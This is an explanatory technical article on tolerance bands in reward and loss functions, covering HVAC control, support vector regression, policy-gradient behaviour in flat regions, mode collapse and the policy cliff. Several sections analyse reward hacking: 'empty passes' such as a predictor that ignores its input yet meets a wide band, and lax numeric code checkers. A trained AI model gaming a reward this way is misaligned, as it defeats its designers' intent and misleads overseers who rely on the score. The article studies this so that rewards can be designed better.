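# Reward functions with tolerance bands and how trained AI systems exploit them

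## Rewards, losses and tolerance bands

A reward function scores outcomes while an AI system trains, and training adjusts the system to raise its expected score. Many reward functions contain a tolerance band, a range of outcomes (usually a target plus or minus some width) that all earn the same score. A reward for heating a house might give full marks at any temperature between 20 and 26 °C. Engineers use tolerance bands to train controllers for buildings, robots and chemical plants, and researchers have started to use them on language models whose answers are numbers. Bands are convenient and often sensible, but within the band a good outcome and a slightly better one earn the same score, so some other part of the training setup determines which one the system learns to produce.

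### Learning from a score

An ordinary thermostat has a tolerance band but does not learn. It switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a set point, the temperature a person has chosen. Switching at one exact temperature would make the heater turn on and off rapidly, so the thermostat leaves a gap between the temperatures at which it switches the heater on and off. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) describe the usual rule in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. The heater turns on once the room has cooled a fixed amount below the set point, turns off at the set point, and in between stays as it was. They put the resulting temperature swing at 1.1 °C or more. A narrower gap reduces the swing, but the heater then switches more often and wears out sooner.

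Reinforcement learning replaces that fixed rule with a learned one, the policy. The policy takes in observations, such as the indoor temperature and the weather, and produces an action, such as more heat or less. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a paper on the magnets that hold plasma inside a fusion reactor, contrasts reinforcement learning with older control methods, which generally aim to keep the error between a desired and a measured value small. A reward can depend on that error too, but it can also combine several errors or penalise something else, such as high currents in the coils. This flexibility makes it easy to write a tolerance band into the reward.

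The policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The gradient of the score is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. Training takes many small steps in that direction. To estimate it, a common family of methods lets the policy vary its actions at random (exploration noise) and then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Each step follows the average of

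R × ∇ log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, R is the total reward that followed, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Suppose every action the policy tries earns the same R. The average is then exactly zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and no action can become likelier without others becoming less likely. Individual samples still jostle the parameters, but on average they push nowhere.

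A loss function does the same job with the sign reversed. It scores errors, and training lowers it. Losses are normally used to fit known answers, where training can differentiate the loss directly and needs no trial actions. An example on a flat stretch of the loss therefore contributes nothing, as with the epsilon-insensitive loss, which is zero for every error up to a width epsilon. A policy on a flat stretch of reward can still learn something if its random variation sometimes carries it over the edge.

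### The band as a formula

Write e for the error, the outcome minus the target, and δ for the width of the band on either side. The hard version of a tolerance band is

r = 1 if |e| ≤ δ, and r = 0 otherwise.

*PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated chemical-process tasks, presents a reward with a tolerance band alongside two without one, the negative absolute error and the negative squared error. An error of 0.1 scores higher than an error of 0.2 under either of those two, but both errors score 1 under a hard band with δ = 0.5.

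Softer versions keep the reward flat inside the band but change how it behaves outside. The `tolerance()` function in *dm_control* (2020), a widely used set of simulated movement tasks, returns 1 inside chosen bounds. Outside them it returns 0, or a value that falls smoothly with distance if the designer supplies a margin. The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), a test environment for building control, penalizes discomfort only outside the comfort range and penalizes energy use separately.

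### Where a reward goes flat

Inside the band, the main reward no longer distinguishes between outcomes, so only secondary penalties rank them. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses a typical penalty, equal to the summed size of the policy's actions, alongside task rewards that run from 0 to 1, in order to find efficient solutions. Wherever the task reward is constant, smaller actions score higher. The policy therefore often still has a learning signal inside a band, but it comes from a term the designer may have thought of as minor.

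A smooth reward can also be nearly flat in practice. *PolicyIK* (2026) trains robot arms to reach a position precisely, using smooth reward terms to guide the approach. Within 1 mm of the goal, these terms change by at most 2% of their range. *PolicyIK* adds other terms for the last part of the movement, including a bonus for each step the arm spends inside the tolerance. Without that bonus, policies more often reached the tolerance and then left it.

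A capped reward is flat only above the cap. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) trains a simulated running animal with a speed term that stays at its maximum for speeds of 10 and above. Running faster increases this term for a policy at a speed of 8, but at 12, running faster or slightly slower doesn't change it. Designers sometimes add a cap when they expect the score to become misleading at high values.

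A hard tolerance band gives zero reward to every outcome outside it, so the policy can't learn which direction to move until it reaches the band by chance. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) uses this effect to make a simulated walking task harder by setting every reward below a threshold to zero. Raising the threshold makes the task harder to explore. A bell-shaped reward causes a milder version of this problem because its tails are almost zero. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) therefore adds a penalty to its bell-shaped comfort reward, so that very bad temperatures score below moderately bad ones.

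These flat regions are easier to notice when the reward is zero than when it is at its maximum. If a policy is so far from the target that its reward stays at zero, the designer looks for the fault. But a policy inside the band or above the cap gets the maximum reward, so it seems to be succeeding.

### Reasons for using a band

One reason to use a tolerance band is noise in the measurements. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to read New York transit alerts and predict how long each disruption would last. The recorded durations were estimates. A language model read each sequence of alerts eight times, and a majority vote decided which alert, if any, announced the end of the disruption. Rewarding a model for matching these durations to the minute would partly reward it for matching their errors. Fang,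 Zha and Di tried bands from 5 to 120 minutes.

Small errors sometimes do not matter. *ADAPT* (2026), on cooling for data centres, penalises server-room temperatures outside 20 to 26 °C. Its designers want the policy to let the temperature vary within this range to save energy through free cooling (cooling with outdoor air). A reward for holding one exact temperature would penalise that variation.

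A third argument concerns stable training, and the evidence for it is mixed. Raw error has no upper limit, and the longest disruption in the transit data lasted 3,752 minutes, over two and a half days. Fang and colleagues argue that errors this large make the gradient estimates erratic and can wreck training, whereas a reward between 0 and 1 cannot grow that large. They also compared a hard band, a plain negative-error reward, and a bounded reward that gives partial credit for closeness, and the partial-credit version did best. Measured by how often predictions fell within five minutes of the truth, plain error was 2.9% worse in relative terms and the hard band 10.6% worse. If bounding the reward were what mattered most, the hard band should have beaten plain error. In this experiment, giving the closer of two near misses a higher reward seems to have mattered more.

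Bands also give people a pass mark they can agree on. A transit agency and a passenger understand "within five minutes" the same way, which is not true of a mean squared error. Fang and colleagues report the share of predictions inside each band because it is easy to read. They also report a graded score because the share does not show differences among near-correct answers.

### Edge settling and empty passes

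People say a policy "exploits" a tolerance band in two different situations. In one, called edge settling, the policy comes to rest near the edge of the band, where full reward stops, because moving further in earns no extra reward.

A house in winter has a comfort band from 20 to 26 °C. In the simplest heat model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, the heating needed to hold a steady temperature is proportional to the gap between indoors and outdoors, so each extra degree indoors takes the same amount of energy. If that energy lowers the reward by 0.2 points and each degree outside the band lowers it by 1 point, holding 23 °C scores 0.6 points worse than holding 20 °C. Holding 19 °C saves 0.2 points of heating but loses 1 point for discomfort, so it scores 0.8 worse than 20 °C. The best temperature is therefore 20 °C, the cold edge of the band. This is true whenever the penalty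 for a degree of discomfort is larger than the penalty for a degree of heating. If the heating penalty is larger, the best temperature lies outside the band. The middle of the band is never optimal. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the agent "maximises the reward exactly as written", and this reward includes no preference for 23 °C.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this form, with the same band, in a simulation of eight houses in Morocco. The study compared a rule-based controller with two policies, one trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

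| Controller | Energy use against the rule-based controller | Time steps with any zone outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | baseline | 46.6% |
| PPO | 2.4% lower | 15.4% |
| SAC | 27.6% lower | 37.8% |

Ziadi and colleagues think SAC explored near the comfort boundaries and allowed violations to save energy, which would fit the arithmetic above. But their figures measure time outside the band, not where the temperature settled inside it, so they are weak evidence for edge settling.

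An empty pass is an output that falls within tolerance although the system has not done the intended work. As a sanity check on the transit data, Fang and colleagues hand-wrote a predictor that ignores the alert and always answers with the average duration in the training data. It is right 3.1% of the time with a tolerance of 5 minutes and 91.4% of the time with a tolerance of 60 minutes. The best language model in their main comparison reached 87.6% at 60 minutes, though the models in that comparison had trained on tighter bands. No model learned to ignore the alert in this way, but a policy trained on a hard 60-minute band could collect most of the available reward by doing so. Automatic code checkers that accept any number close enough to the expected one allow similar empty passes.

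Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way its designer did not intend. Empty passes fairly clearly fit that definition, since a designer who rewards duration forecasts wants forecasts that use the alert. Edge settling fits only sometimes. In ADAPT's data centre, a temperature that drifts towards an edge to save electricity is close to what the designers asked for. If a designer wanted 23 °C but wrote a band because it was easier, the same drift is unwelcome, and the fault is in the reward, which left out that preference. The temperature log would look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designer intended.

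The remedies also differ. For edge settling, the remedy is to add the missing preference to the reward. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* does this by setting its target at the midpoint of the comfort range to keep the policy away from the edges. Adding a preference would do little to prevent an empty pass, which instead requires checking that the work was done or making the band too narrow to hit without doing the work.

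### Flatness in the network's parameters

Machine learning researchers also use "flat" in another sense. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) call a trained policy a flat maximum if its expected total reward stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the network's parameters. This kind of flatness depends on the trained network and its environment, whereas a tolerance band is part of the scoring rule and exists before training starts.

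Lee and Yoon link their kind of flatness to robustness, reasoning that if small changes to the parameters do no harm, small disturbances to the actions should do none either. Their formal result only sets an upper limit on the tolerable disturbance, so much of the practical claim depends on the experiments. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that seeks flatness by training against the worst nearby change to the parameters. On a simulated runner, random noise in the actions cut the ordinary policy's return from 4,758 to 1,469 and the flatter policy's from 6,523 to 4,949. On a simulated walker, both returns dropped sharply, but the flatter policy's stayed higher (2,033 against 607).

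When a comfort reward is flat across a tolerance band, adding an energy penalty can train a policy into a region of parameter space where the reward is not flat. A policy that holds a house at 23 °C can drift a little when its parameters change and still earn the full comfort reward. If the energy penalty pushes the policy to exactly 20 °C, the edge of the band, a small drift in the wrong direction takes it out of the band.

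Some researchers hope that flatness in the parameters will reduce reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts Lee and Yoon's proof to support this. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, treats flattening the reward over its inputs and over the parameters as separate operations, and reports the best protection from doing both. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that flatness helps in general, because hacked solutions do not seem especially brittle. This doubt seems well founded for tolerance bands. The predictor that always gives the average duration would keep nearly all of its 60-minute score if its answer moved by a few minutes, so a search for flat maxima would be unlikely to reject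 it.

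## What an error-tolerant loss does when fitting data

Fitting a curve to known data is the simplest place to see how a tolerance band works, because the data never change and the best fit follows from a short calculation. For an error e, the epsilon-insensitive loss is

L(e) = max(0, |e| − ε).

The loss is zero for errors up to ε, and for larger errors it is the amount by which the error exceeds ε. Points with zero loss lie within a strip called the tube, which extends ε above and below the fitted curve.

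Vladimir Vapnik introduced this loss in the 1990s to extend support vector machines from classifying examples to predicting numbers (regression). A support vector machine that classifies depends on only some of its training examples, the support vectors. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000) explain that Vapnik devised the loss so that regression would share this property. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) calls the resulting estimates robust (extreme values do not distort them much) and sparse (they depend on a limited share of the data). In *A tutorial on support vector regression*, Smola and Schölkopf (2004) give a more practical motive, which is that someone dealing with exchange rates may want to be sure of not losing more than a certain sum and may not care about smaller errors.

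### Five numbers and a tie

Suppose the whole model is one constant, and the data are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 3.0. Squared loss is lowest at the mean, 1.62, which is higher than four of the five values because of the 3.0. Absolute loss is lowest at the median, 1.4. With ε = 0.3, the epsilon-insensitive loss has no single lowest point:

| Constant | Loss from 1.0 | Loss from 1.2 | Loss from 1.4 | Loss from 1.5 | Loss from 3.0 | Total |
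|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Every constant from 1.3 to 1.5 gives a total loss of 1.4, because as the constant rises, the loss from 1.0 grows as fast as the loss from 3.0 shrinks, and the other three points stay inside the tube. Each point outside the tube pulls on the fit with the same strength, however far away it is, so changing the 3.0 to 30 would move the mean to 7.02 but leave the range from 1.3 to 1.5 unchanged.

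Points inside the tube add no loss, so moving the 1.4 to 1.35 doesn't change the fit. But these points still limit which constants tie for the lowest loss. Without the 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, every constant from 1.3 to 2.7 would tie, because no point would start adding loss as the constant rose past 1.5.

### Why the solution is sparse

Support vector regression usually fits a sloping function, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the slopes and b is a constant offset. Smola and Schölkopf choose w and b to minimise

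½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| − ε).

The first term is a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler models, which here means flatter ones. The constant C sets how much weight errors beyond the tube get relative to flatness.

At the minimum, the pull of the data on w must balance the pull of the regulariser. This gives w = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where the coefficient βᵢ measures how hard example i pulls. Its size is C times the slope of the loss at that example's error:

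- Above the tube the loss has a constant slope, so βᵢ = C. Below the tube βᵢ = −C.
- Strictly inside the tube the slope is zero, so βᵢ = 0.
- Exactly on the edge the slope jumps, so βᵢ can take any value between zero and C (or zero and −C on the lower edge).

Smola and Schölkopf reach the same result by treating the tube as a set of constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier, and at the solution the multiplier times the constraint's unused room must equal zero. An example strictly inside the tube has unused room in both of its constraints, so both multipliers are zero.

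A prediction is then f(x) = Σ βᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, and every example with βᵢ = 0 drops out of the sum. The remaining examples are the support vectors. For curved fits, a similarity measure called a kernel replaces the product xᵢ·x. The model must then store its support vectors and compare each new input with all of them, so predictions are faster when there are fewer. A wider tube usually leaves fewer support vectors, although Smola and Schölkopf warn that the number can stay high when the data are noisy.

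### What the regulariser chooses

Where the error loss is flat, the regulariser determines the fit, much as a secondary penalty determines behaviour inside a reward band. Take three points on a line of slope 1: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). With ε = 0.3, and C large enough to keep every point within the tube, the flattest possible line runs from 0.3 at x = 0 to 1.7 at x = 2. Its slope is 0.7, and the first and last points sit on the edge of the tube. The true line also has zero error loss, but its steeper slope gives it a larger regularisation penalty. This is edge settling in ordinary regression, and it makes the slope 30% too small even though the data contain no noise.

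The usual regulariser does not break the tie in the five-number example, however, because it penalises w but not b, and a model that consists of one constant has only b. Smola and Schölkopf's conditions give a lower and an upper limit for b, which coincide only if some example on the edge of the tube has a coefficient strictly between zero and its maximum size. Breaking the tie requires a penalty on the constant itself. A small penalty on its square would select 1.3, the end of the range nearer zero. If the same data were recorded as differences from 2, the same penalty would select the other end, 1.5. The loss is the same at 1.3 and 1.5, so the choice depends on where the scale's zero is.

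### Matching epsilon to the noise

If each recorded value is a true value plus noise, an error much smaller than the usual noise is poor evidence that the fit is wrong. More formally, if the noise distribution is known, the fit that makes the observed data most likely is the one that minimizes the negative logarithm of the noise density. Gaussian noise leads to squared loss, and Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, leads to absolute loss. In Smola and Schölkopf's list, the epsilon-insensitive loss matches noise that is equally likely to take any value within ±ε, with values outside that range becoming exponentially less likely the further out they are. That is an odd shape for noise, so the practical case for the loss depends more on experiments.

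Early results were mixed. In *Support Vector Regression Machines*, Drucker, Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on three artificial functions and on Boston house prices. Ridge regression, which combines squared loss with a penalty on large coefficients, was more accurate on all three functions. On house prices, support vector regression had a mean squared error of 7.2, against 12.4 for an average of many decision trees. When they set ε to zero and made the regulariser negligible, the error on one function rose from 4,944 to 34,506. Since they changed both settings together, this doesn't show how much the tube contributed.

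Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Practical selection of SVM parameters and noise estimation for SVM regression*, came closer to isolating it. Earlier rules had made ε proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Cherkassky and Ma argue that it should also shrink as the number of examples n grows, because noise averages out over a larger sample and smaller errors become informative. Their rule is

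ε = 3σ √(ln n / n).

The paper acknowledges that the factor 3 and the logarithm come from trial and error. For σ = 0.2, the rule gives a tube of about 0.2 with 30 examples and 0.1 with 200. On a simulated curve with 200 examples, the rule had a mean squared error of 0.0019, compared with 0.0022 and 0.0033 for two earlier rules, ε = 0.612σ and ε = 0.8485σ, and 0.0038 with no tube. These figures come from a single random draw of data. With 30 examples from the same curve, the tube cut the error from 0.0129 to 0.0065 and left 43% of the examples as support vectors.

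In averages over 100 draws at a noise level of 0.3, the tube roughly halved the error when the noise was uniform (0.022 against 0.042) but raised it when the noise was Laplacian (0.030 against 0.019), as the theory of noise and losses predicts. Cherkassky and Ma isolated the effect of the loss on a linear problem with 20 inputs by effectively removing the regulariser. With 30 examples, the epsilon-insensitive loss beat squared and absolute loss for every type of noise tested. With 50 examples the three were about equal, and when noise was low the tube had no advantage over squared loss. So a tolerance band seems to help most when data are few and noisy.

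Such rules need an estimate of the noise. Cherkassky and Ma get one from the scatter of the data around a very flexible preliminary fit. In a variant by Schölkopf, Bartlett and colleagues, the user instead chooses a fraction, and the algorithm adjusts the tube so that at most that fraction of the data lies outside it.

### Huber and hinge losses

A loss can penalize small errors lightly without being flat near zero. The Huber loss equals ½e² for errors up to a threshold k and k|e| − ½k² beyond it. Large errors pull with a fixed strength, as they do under the epsilon-insensitive loss, but small errors pull in proportion to their size. On the five numbers with k = 0.3, the best constant is 1.37, the mean of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, because 1.0 and 3.0 pull equally hard in opposite directions. Under the epsilon-insensitive loss, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 have no pull.

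The Huber loss has no flat region, so its solutions aren't sparse. Smola and Schölkopf caution that this lack of sparsity can make predictions extremely slow on large datasets. A neural network doesn't store its training examples, so prediction speed is a weak reason to give its loss a flat region.

Classifiers use a similar but one-sided loss called the hinge loss. *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (Evgeniou et al.) lists it alongside the squared and epsilon-insensitive losses. If the correct label y is +1 or −1 and the model outputs a score s, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys). The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1. Moving the score further in that direction doesn't change the loss, just as exceeding the cap doesn't change a capped reward.

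A model that minimises the hinge loss learns which label is more likely but not how likely it is, because the hinge loss is not a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. Suppose 60% of the examples with some input have the label +1. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.2s, which is lowest at s = 1. Above 1, it rises because the loss on the other 40% keeps growing. The best score would still be 1 if 99% of the examples had the label +1.

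### Giving credit inside the tube

Anand, Rastogi and Chandra (2019), in *Support Vector Regression via a Combined Reward Cum Penalty Loss Function*, object that the epsilon-insensitive loss wastes the information in points inside the tube, and that a badly chosen ε can waste a great deal of it. They propose

L(e) = max(τ₂(|e| − ε), τ₁(|e| − ε)), with τ₂ ≥ τ₁ ≥ 0.

Outside the tube, the loss rises by τ₂ for each unit of error. Inside it, the loss is negative, which the paper calls a reward, and the reward is largest at the centre. Setting τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1 recovers Vapnik's loss. A positive τ₁ gives the loss a slope inside the tube, and this slope can change the best fit. The negative values have no effect of their own, because adding a constant to a loss never changes the best fit. On the five numbers, any positive τ₁ breaks the tie and selects 1.4.

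Anand and colleagues say that their method uses every training point, depends less on the choice of ε, and remains robust and sparse. In one simulation, they trained it on 300 noisy points from a straight line, after turning five of them into outliers. Its error on clean test points was almost always lower than that of standard support vector regression, whatever the value of ε.

The paper's claim of sparsity is hard to reconcile with its definition of the loss. If the loss slopes inside the tube, points there generally affect the fit and need their own coefficients. The optimisation problem derived from the loss does give sparse solutions, but apparently because it cancels the reward for points inside the tube. It scores each point with the sum of two variables, one for errors above the fit and one for errors below. When a point inside the tube moves towards the centre, the reward in one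 variable grows by exactly as much as the reward in the other shrinks, so the total doesn't change. The problem is then the same as standard support vector regression with C multiplied by τ₂ − τ₁. If the experiments solved this version, the reported gains came from a different value of C and not from a reward inside the tube. The loss as originally defined does include that reward, but its solutions are generally not sparse.

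### From fixed data to a policy's own outcomes

Smola and Schölkopf assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so changing the fitted function does not change the data. The loss from any one example may be flat while other examples, above and below the tube, still constrain the fit. Among the five numbers, the 1.0 and the 3.0 keep the constant between 1.3 and 1.5, and at least one point inside the tube would add loss if the constant left that range.

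A policy produces the outcomes that determine its score. Once the policy in the heated house can keep every reading inside the comfort band, no readings outside it remain to counter a shift in temperature, so even a small energy penalty can move all the readings to the cold edge. The policy's choices also determine what it learns from next. If it settles at that edge, it gathers most of its later experience there and encounters warmer temperatures only through exploration noise.

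## How a learned policy behaves inside a flat region

Suppose a quantity has a target of 0 and a hard tolerance band from −1 to +1, with a reward of 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. The quantity rests at +3 if the policy does nothing, and each unit the policy moves it subtracts 0.1 from the score. With perfect control, the policy scores highest by stopping at the near edge of the band, which earns 0.8 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.2), compared with 0.7 for going all the way to the target and 0 for doing nothing.

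Control is never perfect, so a policy's outcomes vary, and where the policy settles depends on how much they vary. Once the policy is inside the band, its learning signal fades, and the penalty on movement then pushes it towards the edge. Without such a penalty, many policies tie for the best score, and small differences in the reward or the training can determine which one the system learns.

### Noise smooths a hard band

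Suppose the policy sets a mean outcome m, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s scatters the actual outcomes around it. The expected reward is the chance of landing in the band,

P(m) = Φ((1 − m)/s) − Φ((−1 − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. When s is small compared with the band, P is close to 1 in the middle, about one half at each edge and close to 0 far outside. It changes smoothly in between, even though the reward itself jumps.

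*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through the same effect for a single step from 0 to 1. Averaging over the noise gives the step a slope everywhere, although the step itself is flat except at the jump. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (2022) uses this to explain why reinforcement learning, with its exploration noise, works on problems where ordinary gradient methods fail.

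The noise only helps if the training method compares the scores of different outcomes. Some simulators let the method differentiate the score at each sampled outcome instead. On a hard band all of those derivatives are zero, so the estimated slope is too. Suh and colleagues point out that this estimate also has zero variance, which makes it look precise when it is wrong. Comparing scores avoids the error but gives noisy estimates. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that uses score comparisons to detect jumps in the score. The paper found that the method needed tuning for each task, and that controlling the variance often mattered more in practice than detecting the jumps.

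*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states that the smoothed slope of a differentiable function approaches the original slope as the noise shrinks. A hard band is not differentiable at its edges, but everywhere else its smoothed slope also approaches the original slope, which is zero.

### Learning fades after the policy enters

Leave out the movement cost for now and set s = 0.1. The middle of the band is then the best place to aim, because it is furthest from both edges. But the slope that leads there almost disappears:

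| Mean outcome | Gain in expected reward per unit moved inwards | Outcomes that miss the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.5 | 0.000015 | 1 in 3.5 million |

If each training step is proportional to the slope, moving from 0.7 to 0.5 takes about 1,600 times as many steps as moving from 1.0 to 0.7.

Learning can stop altogether when the slope is estimated from sampled outcomes. Training usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, from every score to reduce the variance of its estimates. When every outcome in a batch lands in the band, every score equals the average, so the estimated slope is exactly zero. A batch of a few thousand outcomes usually includes some misses at 0.7 but almost never includes any at 0.5. So a policy that enters the band from above tends to stop in the upper part, and one that enters from below tends to stop in the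 lower part.

The slope also shrinks toward zero far outside the band. At the resting point of +3, about one outcome in 32,000 lands in the band when s = 0.5. When s = 0.1, the band is twenty standard deviations away, so practically none do.

The movement penalty makes this worse. With s = 0.5, a small move down from +3 incurs a penalty of 0.1 per unit and raises the expected reward by only 0.0003 per unit. The gain exceeds the penalty only once the mean is below about 2.02, or below 1.27 when s = 0.1. Doing nothing is therefore a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a large change would make it much better. The calculations below assume the policy is already close to the band, perhaps because the reward outside it slopes towards the target.

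### A secondary cost pulls the policy towards the edge

With the movement cost restored, the expected score is P(m) − 0.1(3 − m). Aiming closer to the near edge saves 0.1 per unit but makes misses more likely. The best mean outcome is the one where these effects balance,

[φ((1 − m)/s) − φ((1 + m)/s)] / s = 0.1,

where φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve. The first term is the density of outcomes at the near edge, and the second is the density at the far edge, which matters only when the noise is large. So the policy gains by moving outwards until outcomes at the near edge become dense enough for the extra misses to cancel the saving.

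| Noise s | Best mean outcome | Margin to the edge | Margin divided by s | Outcomes outside the band | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.885 | 1.8 | 5.1% | 0.660 |
| 0.1 | 0.728 | 0.272 | 2.7 | 0.33% | 0.770 |
| 0.02 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 3.3 | 0.06% | 0.793 |

A more precise policy sits closer to the edge. It keeps a safety margin, but only as large as its own noise makes worthwhile. If c is the cost per unit and the far edge is too distant to matter, the margin is

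s √(2 ln(0.4 / (c s))).

The margin shrinks almost in proportion to the noise but, because of the logarithm, hardly depends on the cost. With s = 0.1, cutting the cost tenfold only moves the best mean from 0.728 to 0.654, and doubling it moves the mean to 0.755. Giving the secondary cost less weight is therefore a poor way to bring a policy back to the middle. A slope inside the band, such as the midpoint target in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, counteracts the cost more directly.

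The expected score also rises as the noise falls. Many training methods let the policy adjust its own exploration noise, and here the policy would gain by reducing that noise. The best mean then moves outwards during training, so a policy with a comfortable margin early on may have very little at the end.

Building control offers some evidence for this kind of margin. *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022) compared learned heating and cooling controllers with an optimiser that knew the measurement noise in advance. When the comfort bounds tightened, the learned controllers usually heated or cooled slightly more than necessary. The paper attributes this to noisy readings, which could jump outside the comfort zone and trigger a penalty. The optimiser could allow for each error, so it didn't need the same margin.

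In one case, the learned controller also moved towards the lower-energy edge of the band. When the bounds relaxed, it stopped heating slightly earlier than the optimiser did. It used 10.29 kWh against the optimiser's 10.66, and had 13.2 kelvin-hours of comfort violations against 12.4 (a kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour). Both observations fit the calculation, but a stronger test would be to vary the noise and check whether the margin changed.

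### Larger disturbances after training

The margin suits the noise the policy trained with. If conditions become rougher in use, and the policy can't detect the change and adjust, the share of outcomes inside the band falls:

| Mean outcome | Noise in use 0.02 | Noise in use 0.1 | Noise in use 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.935 (best for 0.02) | 99.9% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.728 (best for 0.1) | 100% | 99.7% | 71% |
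| 0.115 (best for 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0 (the target) | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A constant offset can do more damage than extra scatter. Suppose a worn part raises every outcome by 0.1. The policy aimed at 0.935 now averages 1.035, and with s = 0.02 only 4% of its outcomes stay in the band. A policy aimed at the target would hardly be affected. Tests run under the training conditions would not reveal this weakness, because the policy aimed at 0.935 scores highest there.

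Suh and colleagues list robustness among the benefits of training with noise. In one of their examples, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum to it as possible. Without noise, following the slope makes the ball miss the bar. With noise, the best throw lies inside the safe region, because throws near the limit sometimes miss, which lowers their average score. This only protects against disturbances up to about the size of the noise used in training.

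Training a policy with larger disturbances than it will normally meet gives it a wider margin. In the running example, a policy trained with s = 0.5 and used with s = 0.1 incurs about 0.06 more in movement penalties than one trained with s = 0.1, but it still lands in the band 95% of the time if the noise rises to 0.5. Whether the wider margin is worth the extra penalty depends on how bad a miss is in reality, which a reward of 1 or 0 may not represent well.

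### Ties and the policy cliff

Without noise or a movement penalty, every outcome from −1 to +1 scores exactly 1. Similarly, when a language model trains on a pass/fail check, every passing answer gets the same score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies are then optimal. A model that always gives the same passing answer scores as well as one that mixes many passing answers in any proportions.

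The starting point can break such a tie. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified policy that chooses directly among a list of outcomes. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under idealised training,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

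If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains probability faster. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the two probabilities grows exponentially and that the policy inevitably collapses onto a few outcomes.

Predicting a complete collapse onto one answer seems too strong when passing answers tie exactly. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches the reward for passing, so the advantage of every passing answer approaches zero and the drift slows. Suppose two passing answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a failing answer has the remaining 0.5. By the time the policy passes 99% of the time, the equation gives the first answer about 83% of the passing probability, up from 60%. Its share keeps growing after that, but more and more slowly.

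A small change in the reward can also break the tie, and the policy may then switch actions suddenly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves this for any rule that picks one best action in each situation. If a finite number of actions (at least two) tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one that the rule had not picked the only best action, and the rule then switches to it completely.

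The proof constructs such a reward by raising the long-run value of one tied action by a small amount ε, leaving the other tied actions alone, and working backwards to the reward that would produce those values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight (below 1) that training gives to the next step's value. However small ε is, the raised action is now the only best one, so the optimal policy must choose it. Randomising doesn't avoid the jump. If the original policy split its choices evenly between two tied actions, half of its probability moves at once. Xu also proves the reverse, that the optimal policy changes continuously if every situation has only one best action, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it.

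A small change in the reward can make the behaviour jump from one tied action to another, but the best achievable score changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change in the reward, so a designer who watches only the score may not notice. The jump matters when the tied actions differ in some way that the reward leaves out, such as style, safety or distance from the band edge.

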